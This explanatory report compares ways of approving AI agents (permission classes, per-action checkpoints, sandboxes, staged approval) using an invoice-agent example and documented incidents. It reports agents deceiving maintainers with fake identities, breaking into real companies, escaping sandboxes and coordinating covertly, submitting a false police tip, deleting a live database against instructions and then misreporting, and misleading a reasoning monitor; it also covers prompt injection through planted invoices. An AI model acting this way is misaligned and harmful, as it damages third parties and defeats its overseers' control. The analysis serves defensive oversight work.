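The command is short and looks routine, but it doesn't show what the script does. A person reviewing the command sees the same line as the software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a nearly identical example and finds that such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed.

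If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the checkpoint can examine its contents, as Anthropic's approver is designed to do. If a colleague left the script in a shared folder, the approver doesn't receive its contents, because Anthropic removes the results of file reads from the approver's input. If the script downloads further instructions when it runs, even a careful reading beforehand wouldn't reveal its effect.

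The company then has three options. It can refuse every command it can't interpret, which would make a coding agent nearly useless but might suit an invoice agent. It can assume that the script will do the worst thing its permissions allow, which means classifying by permission again. Or it can run the script in an environment where software checks each file and network operation separately, since these can be interpreted even when the whole script can't. Kaptein and colleagues favour this last approach, though they consider connecting such an environment to the checkpoint an unsolved engineering problem.

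### The four events at the checkpoint

Suppose the company has a checkpoint that covers all the invoice agent's tool calls and remembers its path.

| Event | What reaches the checkpoint | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A user connects the supplier portal | Perhaps nothing, because the user acts and not the agent | Judge each later write to the portal |
| A cloud job arrives with access to the store of secrets | A request for a text-recognition job | Allow it, since the request doesn't mention the account |
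| The agent starts a sub-agent with its own token | A request to start a sub-agent | Refuse the full token, and judge the sub-agent's actions |
| The agent reads the planted invoice | A routine request to read an invoice | Allow it, and judge whatever the agent does next |

The checkpoint handles the portal well if it has rules for the portal's fields. For example, it can allow a new delivery date but refer a change of bank details to a person for review.

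Action-by-action checking is weakest for the cloud job, because the request doesn't show which account comes with the job. If the agent later asks for the payment credential through an ordinary tool, the checkpoint can refuse. But code inside the job can read the credential without going through the checkpoint, unless the company also has a gate for new resources.

The sub-agent's actions need the same checkpoint and history as the invoice agent's. Otherwise, the invoice agent could read the purchase orders while the sub-agent sent the message, and neither agent's history would contain both steps. Auto mode checks the task when an agent hands it over, because the instruction looks like a user's once it is in the sub-agent's context. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results.

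Judging actions works best against attacks like the planted invoice, because the checkpoint only has to recognise the harmful request that follows, not the malicious text itself. If the agent tries to read the payment credential, the firm prohibition stops it. If the agent tries to draft a payment of a normal amount to a new account, neither the type of action nor the amount looks wrong. The checkpoint then needs a rule that compares the account with the one on file, and the company needs to be sure that the agent hasn't already changed that record through the portal.

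### The policy is approved in advance too

Someone has to define such a rule before the invoice arrives, along with the score's weights, the sensitivity labels, the list of trusted destinations and the forbidden combinations. A company that judges every action at runtime therefore still relies on an earlier approval, but that approval covers a policy instead of a risk class.

This is an improvement, because a policy's decisions can change with the agent's situation. But the rest of the policy, like the list of forbidden pairs, goes out of date when the user connects the portal, because the new tools have no sensitivity labels and no rule mentions bank details. Muruaga's proof that forbidden outcomes can't occur assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session. Kaptein and colleagues would treat the added tool as a change to the agent's definition and require the company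 to register the agent again.

Changes to the policy therefore need their own check. The latest version of Progent uses a program to determine whether each proposed change narrows or expands what the agent may do. It applies narrower rules automatically and requires explicit approval for broader ones. With a similar system, the company could let its software cut off the agent's access to the portal within seconds of a suspicious request, but a person would have to decide what the agent may write there in the first place.

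## What do security incidents show about approval and permissions?

Published incidents show how advance decisions about an agent can fail. For each incident, it helps to ask which permissions the agent had when someone approved it, which it gained later, which action caused the harm, and which of the three classifications would have flagged the danger and when.

The best-documented cases come from tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a customer's agent from hacking. Three simpler cases come from ordinary business use.

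### Internet access that the testers granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in July 2026 by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' filters switched off.

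In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The breakdown below combines AISI's figures with the number of Mythos 5 runs involved, which comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
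| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other AI tools to read them. In a related case, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

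The most serious attempts failed. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the last morning, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself, and thinks such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

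No agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The agents didn't need to, because they already had internet access. According to AISI, other causes were the agents' persistence and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

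Another cause was that the approval was out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and writes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The model had changed, even though the permission had not. With the invoice agent, the permissions changed while the model stayed the same.

A risk class based on ability would therefore have helped here if AISI had tied it to particular models and reassessed it when Mythos 5 arrived. A class based on permissions would have flagged the open internet access before the first run, but it would also have flagged it for the earlier models, and AISI had already accepted that risk.

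The choice of permission rule also matters. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have two of three risky properties, so it might well have permitted this agent, which read untrusted material and could communicate externally but apparently had no access to private data on its isolated machine. A more revealing measure is the maximum completed effect, the worst outcome that can occur before someone makes an independent decision. For the malicious code, the first person to make that decision was a maintainer outside AISI who had no part in the test.

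A checkpoint for each action could have stopped the agent when it first tried to submit the code, but only if the checkpoint had included a rule about contacting outsiders, which nobody had thought necessary.

### Internet access that nobody knew about

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past cybersecurity runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the tests had left the connection open.

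The three incidents went as follows:

- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
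- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as severe.

The approval record was wrong from the start. The invoice agent's reviewer made a similar mistake by approving text-recognition jobs without knowing about the service account. The stolen credentials increased the agents' effective authority during the runs, but the agents could only steal them because the connection was open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of other tests found more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in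 outside the sandbox.

A permission class based on the paperwork would have missed the danger, because the paperwork listed no internet access. Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk". Someone would have had to check for an internet connection from inside the test machine, which takes minutes.

Ability was also a weak guide, because the break-ins used basic techniques and a threshold for exceptional hacking skill wouldn't have separated the dangerous models from the others. A model's willingness to attack a target that might be real mattered more, and Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of this. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model's risk class would need to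 reflect this willingness as well as its skill.

Anthropic also tested whether its present checks would have caught the three original incidents.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters used with Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's check of each action | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that block actions live | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

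Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Other checkpoints could be misled in the same way. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the model that approves actions in auto mode.

Anthropic's interpretation also changed within six weeks. In July it considered the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will notice when its approval doesn't fit the situation and stop by itself.

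### A tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee that protected some data, and using link shorteners to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

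The form submission is the easiest case to follow because the police department also disclosed it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

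The agent gained no permissions during this incident, which consisted of a single form submission. It could already open pages and submit forms. Classifying it by ability would not have helped, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and filling in a form takes little skill. Permission to submit forms sounds routine, so a reviewer would have had to consider the most harmful form on the internet to recognize the risk. A checkpoint could have caught the submission if it had included a check of the form's site.

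The other categories are less clear-cut. An agent that reaches data without paying the required fee has extended its own access without anyone granting it. The link-shortening cases are similar but smaller in scale. The agent used an ordinary public service to get around the reviewer's limit on the fetching tool, so a permission list would still show the limit as in force.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company doesn't say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. It also withheld details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell how many of these cases depended on access the agent gained during the task.

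### Access that agents gained during the work

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest example of agents gaining access. Agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Officially, the agents had few permissions. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They could install software through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and used what they gained to reach more systems. The first three events below took place during training, and the later ones around a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym.

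| Date in 2026 | What the agents gained or did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team noticed disallowed access in late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service |
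| 8 July | Reached the internet again and rebuilt their message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access | |
| 11–12 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and collected more credentials | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Detected unusual activity and began stopping the tests |

A second review fails in the same way as the first if nobody tells the reviewer what has changed. The entry for 4 to 8 July is an example. OpenAI reconsidered whether the tests were safe, blocked a known route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although another team had seen signs of both problems in May. The agents had internet access again by 8 July.

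The message board also let agents delegate to each other without any person setting this up. Agents with separate tasks passed each other credentials and methods. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An approver checking either agent's permissions would have found no link between the two. Some other agents refused to take part.

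Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's investigators reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI (2026) later added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services.

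Hugging Face's own permissions also contributed to the breach. The intruders got into a program that processes datasets, collected cloud and cluster credentials from there, and moved into several internal clusters. The invoice agent's cloud job was dangerous for much the same reason. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the intruders did after the initial entry, and that the remedy is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

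A risk class based on ability would have been high from the start, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how well its models could hack. Ability also depended on the conditions. The agents mainly responsible had been allowed to reason for an extremely long time, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, so when a task was impossible they had a reason to keep looking for more access.

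A reviewer who classified the agents by their permission list would have rated them low risk. The closure calculation, which works out everything an agent could obtain from its starting permissions, would have given the same rating if the reviewer assumed the package service would do only what it was meant to do. The reviewer could not have included an unknown flaw in the calculation, but could have seen that a single program stood between the agents and the internet, and asked what would happen if it failed.

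Checks on each action would probably have helped most. When OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded runs, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither safeguard was running during the original tests, and both results are retrospective and come from a company that had already studied the incident. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 also shows that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it.

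### Three cases from ordinary use

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible.

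The agent had gained no new permissions since it started work. It already had write access to the live database, and nothing enforced the ban on changes, which was only an instruction in its prompt. A permissions reviewer could have flagged this on the first day by asking whether the agent needed access to live data. A checkpoint could have caught the destructive command before it ran. The model's ability hardly mattered, since deleting a database takes one command.

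In August 2025, attackers stole data using access that companies had delegated to Salesloft Drift, a chat product for talking to potential customers on company websites. Many companies had given Drift OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce between about 8 and 18 August. It estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

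The attackers took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems and used them without going through the chatbot, so checking the chatbot's actions would not have revealed the attack. Only Salesforce, or a company watching its Salesforce logs, could have noticed that a chat product's tokens were suddenly being used to export records in bulk. A permission review when each customer first connected Drift could have flagged how much the tokens could access and how long they lasted.

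The attackers also searched the stolen records for more credentials. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in text that customers and staff had left in support cases. A list of Drift's permissions would not have included those tokens, but anyone who could read the support cases could obtain them. The invoice agent's permission to read a mailbox carries the same risk if colleagues email each other passwords.

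In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious update to postmark-mcp, a third-party package that let agents send email through Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next one added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The package had been getting about 1,500 downloads a week.

The agents' permissions didn't change, since they could send email both before and after the update. A checkpoint between the agent and the tool would have received a normal request with the right recipient, because the package added the extra recipient afterwards. Reviewers checking permissions might have questioned giving an unofficial package access to all outgoing mail, but they wouldn't have found a fault in the code at the time. To prevent or detect this, the company would have had to pin the approved version and inspect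 each update, or monitor what the package sent out.

### How many cases turned on a later permission?

There are seven cases, counting Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents as one and the police tip as another. In five of them (AISI's test, Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents, the police tip, Replit and Drift), the decisive access existed at the start. Only OpenAI's incident depended mainly on access that agents gained while running. The postmark-mcp case depended on a tool that changed while the permission stayed the same.

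On this evidence, a stricter first approval would have prevented more of the cases than recalculating each agent's class during its task. Three of the five approvals allowed more than the work required or than anyone could supervise. Anthropic's record of its tests was false, and AISI's approval was based on earlier models. Software that recalculated a class only when a permission changed would not have done so on the day the Replit agent deleted the database, because no permission changed that day.

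But access gained later often made the incidents worse. Anthropic's agents used stolen credentials to get further into their victims' systems, and the Drift attackers used them to get into services that Drift had never been connected to. In the OpenAI incident, agents that started with access to one package service ended up running commands on another company's servers. Checks during the task limit how far access can spread from the starting points that an initial review allows.

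None of the seven cases resembles the first event in the invoice example, where an employee connects a new tool during a task. Such additions may rarely cause harm. Companies may also fail to recognise them afterwards, since an agent that misuses a newly connected tool looks much like one that had the tool all along.

These seven cases can't show how often incidents happen. Each is included because it is well documented or isolates one mechanism, and a different selection could change the count. Published rates also vary greatly. Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8 per cent), while Anthropic found serious incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004 per cent). AISI used a very hard task and gave agents internet access in every run, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably never had a working connection.

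Disclosure is selective too. The organisations that published the most detail were AI developers and a testing institute, which keep full transcripts and can search them. Anthropic had reached two victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An ordinary company with an invoice agent may have no transcripts to search and little reason to publish what it finds.

The tests also differed from normal use because the agents were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the prompt and software from its public product could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The three business cases partly address this objection because they happened to paying customers or ordinary users, but all three date from 2025 and none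 involved unusual skill by a model.

The table applies the four questions to each case. The answers in the last column benefit from hindsight. For example, a rule that flags every agent with open internet access would have flagged AISI's test, but it would also have flagged the 112 runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Case | Access at approval | Gained later | Harmful action | What would have flagged it, and when |
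|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet, granted on purpose | Online accounts | Submitting malicious code and deceiving people | Ability, when the new model arrived; permission, before the first run; action, at the first contact with outsiders |
| Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, disclosed from July 2026 | None on paper, open internet in fact | Victims' credentials | Breaking into real organisations | Permission, only if someone tested the connection; action, during the run in most cases |
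| Police tip, July 2026 | Browsing and submitting forms | Nothing | Sending a false tip | Permission, if a reviewer considered sensitive forms; action, at submission |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | A package service, no direct internet | Internet access, credentials and administrator rights | Breaking into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Ability, before the test; permission, if a reviewer assumed the package service could fail; action, over a day before the Hugging Face break-in |
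| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to a live database | Nothing | Deleting the database | Permission, on the first day; action, just before the command |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce records | Credentials found in those records, by the attackers | Exporting records in bulk | Permission, when each customer connected Drift; action, only at Salesforce |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Sending email through an outside package | Nothing, but the package changed | Copying every email to a stranger | None from the agent's side; a check of the update or of the package's own traffic |

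## Can a sandbox make a one-time approval hold?

In five of the seven incidents, the agent had the access that mattered from the start, and in several that access then spread. A company could try to address both problems by approving a boundary instead of a list of permissions. The reviewer decides which files, network addresses and accounts the agent may ever reach, and a sandbox enforces those limits. Inside the boundary, the agent can write scripts, start sub-agents and combine its tools in new ways without another review.

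A sandbox is an approved envelope that software enforces. The closure calculation only predicts what an agent could reach, so it fails if the reviewer overlooks a path, but a sandbox blocks any path that isn't on its allowed list, even if the reviewer never thought of it. The approval can then hold as long as all of the agent's actions go through the sandbox's boundary and nobody changes that boundary.

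### What each layer closes

A sandbox for an agent can have four layers, and each closes different routes to new access.

| Layer | How it works | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | The operating system refuses reads or writes outside chosen folders | Finding passwords elsewhere on the computer, leaving scripts in shared folders | Secrets inside the chosen folders |
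| Network destinations | A proxy, a program that forwards traffic, passes only traffic to approved addresses | Contacting unlisted tool servers, getting a service account's token from the cloud's metadata address | Everything that an approved address offers |
| Process or virtual-machine isolation | Programs that the agent starts get the same limits, and a virtual machine (a simulated separate computer) also hides the rest of the real one | Gaining access through self-written tools or local sub-agents | Tools and jobs that run elsewhere |
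| Credentials kept outside | The agent sends its requests through a proxy, which adds the real credential | Copying a token or passing it to a sub-agent | Misusing the proxy during the task |

The file and network layers depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, while one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

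The same article describes the credential layer in the web version of Claude Code. When the agent uploads code to GitHub, it sends the change to a proxy, using a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the upload (for example, that the code is going to the agreed branch) and only then adds the user's real GitHub token. The agent never holds that token, so it can't print it or pass it to a sub-agent.

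This kind of boundary works even when a request looks harmless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences against third-party instructions had nothing to detect. Blocking access to either the credential files or the outside address would have stopped the theft, whoever wrote the prompt.

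None of the layers controls what happens on somebody else's system. If the operator of a remote tool rewrites it, the agent's traffic still goes to the same approved address. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises companies to run any other remote tool on fake data first.

### Defaults in current products

The main coding agents come with sandboxes, but their default limits differ. The table is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Sandboxing*.

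| | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Claude Code on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on at first? | Yes | Yes | No, the user turns it on |
| Network access | None | During setup only | Approved domains only |
| Where commands can write | The current workspace | An isolated container | The current folder and its subfolders |
| How the boundary widens | A user or an automatic reviewer approves a command that needs more access, or someone changes the settings | Someone enables internet access for that environment | A user approves a new domain, or a command that runs outside the sandbox |
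| What an administrator can restrict | Who may review requests, and the reviewer's policy | | New domains, and commands outside the sandbox |

The cloud version of Codex handles secrets well, using them during setup, for instance to install software, and removing them before the agent starts work. The local version keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only, including `.codex`, presumably so that the agent can't rewrite its own settings. But if a user turns on network access on their computer, it is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate feature that limits the destinations.

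Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in file tools and any connected MCP tools follow the ordinary permission rules, so the sandbox wouldn't stop an employee from connecting a supplier portal. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer but not write to it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, unless someone has changed that setting.

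The company's settings may not show where the sandbox's boundary is. If an administrator allows writing to one folder and a user adds another, Claude Code combines the two lists, so an approver who had read only the administrator's list would not know every folder the agent could write to. For domains and readable folders, an administrator can set Claude Code to ignore users' additions.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a stricter design because its users often can't judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen, and administrators can limit that choice. Credentials stay outside the machine, which gets a narrower token for each session. In the first version, no program had the authority to grant an exception. But Anthropic notes that the limit on what the agent can reach applies only until the user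 adds connectors. For an invoice agent built this way, the user or an administrator would still decide whether to connect the portal.

### How often agents need to cross the boundary

Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025. Its announcement, translated into Japanese as *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The figure counts interruptions, so it isn't evidence of how much harm the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's staff may work differently from other companies' employees.

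There is newer data on Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox;
- 713 needed to cross the boundary, and the automatic reviewer approved them;
- 7 needed to cross it and the reviewer refused, after which the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

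The two companies measured different things, but both results suggest that most coding work fits inside a fixed boundary. At the rate in the snapshot, an agent that takes 1,000 actions during a long task crosses its boundary about 72 times. Many crossings are routine, such as a network call or a short script, but they are a problem for a one-time approval because each is an exception to what the first reviewer approved. The automatic reviewer can judge these exceptions quickly, but the company is then relying on a separate classification of each action that crosses the boundary.

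### Approval by stage at OpenAI

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main change on 23 October. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages in a model's life. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the safeguards at each stage.

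| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and environments | The same training and filters, plus investigation of suspicious users afterwards |

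During research, OpenAI surrounds a model with three barriers: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the entire computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. It also monitors everything its frontier models produce, and if it detects that one has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

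OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all research jobs that run models and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It stops them through the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. In September, a research agent gained limited internet access despite the isolation. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Halting output faster would have saved little of that time, but the automatic stop could save much more because it doesn't wait for a person's decision. After the incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable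 models until 1 October and added two further barriers.

Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its planned safeguards. Each approval applies to a model inside a particular boundary, so a researcher can give an agent a new task without another stage review. But when staff start using the model for everyday work, it can reach Slack and the source code, which the research approval barely covers. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk, even though the public still has no access.

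Approval by stage works because the company decides when to widen the boundary, as with the planned changes that medical device regulators approve. But once staff are using a model, an employee's agent can gain a tool mid-task without the model entering a new stage, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and automatic review to catch problems. For research, OpenAI wants more frequent decisions, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

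### Where a fixed boundary gives way

An agent can still do harm through an approved destination. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so its sandbox allowed that address. An outside party reported that a malicious file containing an access key to the attacker's account on that service could make the agent upload the user's other files to that account. The sandbox would allow the upload because it was designed to check only the destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token. The agents in AISI's test also acted through internet access that their sandbox allowed.

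A reviewer should therefore approve both the address and the operations the agent may perform there, such as updating a delivery date. The network filter built into Claude Code can't enforce limits on operations because it doesn't read encrypted traffic. A company would need its own proxy, or a gateway like the one described earlier for the supplier portal.

A shared service can also connect two sandboxes. OpenAI's agents used a package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges. OpenAI also reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume.

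Ordinary office software can connect agents in the same way. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A reviewer calculating what an agent could reach should count two sandboxes as one if both can write to and read from the same place. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for any work that must not share data.

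People also loosen the sandbox's limits because they get in the way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Since an agent can write any program in Python, this rule removes most of the protection. Other users switch to full access, which has no sandbox. Claude Code users can approve a network address once and leave it open for later tasks. Some popular software, such as Docker, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside.

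The agent may add to this pressure. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code prompts the model to analyse the failure, and the model may ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The user has to agree, but by then agreeing looks like the way to finish the task. An administrator can turn this option off.

Isolation can itself fail, and in Anthropic's experience the weak parts were ones it had built itself rather than widely used components.

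### What isolation costs

Stricter isolation reduces what an agent can do. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it works in a temporary container that disappears after the session. This limits the damage Claude could do, but it also prevents Claude from opening the user's own files or keeping a workspace for the next day. An invoice agent under the same limits couldn't remember that a supplier had already corrected an invoice unless the company stored that fact elsewhere.

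Isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to supervise. At first, Claude Cowork ran the entire agent inside its virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the tools installed on the user's computer, partly because some needed to work with local databases. Corporate security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

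Monitoring also takes compute and staff time. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. An ordinary company wouldn't need monitoring on that scale for an invoice agent, but someone would still have to read the alerts.

Designers can sometimes safely restore some of the function a sandbox removes. Codex searches a stored index of web pages by default instead of fetching live ones, so the agent can look things up while its commands have no network access. The stored pages may still contain planted instructions and can be out of date.

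### A boundary for the invoice agent

Suppose the company writes the following boundary before the invoice agent starts work:

- **Files:** the agent can read and write in one working folder, which it can't share.
- **Network:** it can contact only a company gateway, which offers four operations: reading an invoice, reading a purchase order, starting text recognition and drafting a payment.
- **Cloud jobs:** the gateway starts one fixed program, under an account that can read scanned invoices and nothing else.
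- **Credentials:** the gateway holds them, and the agent gets a session token that works only there and expires after each batch.
- **Tools and sub-agents:** every tool call goes through the gateway, and any sub-agent runs in the same sandbox.
- **Effects:** no payment leaves the company until a person releases it.

The four events then turn out differently.

| Event | What happens | Is it contained? |
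|---|---|---|
| A user connects the supplier portal | The connection fails, because the gateway doesn't offer the portal | Yes, but the user can't do what they wanted |
| A cloud job arrives with a service account | The account can't read the store of secrets | Only because the boundary includes the cloud account |
| The agent starts a sub-agent and passes on its token | The sub-agent has the same four operations until the token expires | Yes |
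| The agent reads the planted invoice | It may draft a misleading payment | The damage is limited to what a person releases |

A sandbox has to cover the settings that determine what access new resources receive, as well as the agent's process. The cloud job runs on the cloud provider's computers, so it could still have read the payment credential if the company had isolated only the agent's process.

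The planted invoice can still lead to a misleading draft, but the boundary prevents the attacker from doing anything worse than the reviewer accepted.

The user with the supplier portal now has to ask for a wider boundary. The company can add, test and approve one gateway operation, such as changing a delivery date. If the request takes three weeks, the user will probably paste the data into the portal by hand or find another agent with fewer limits.

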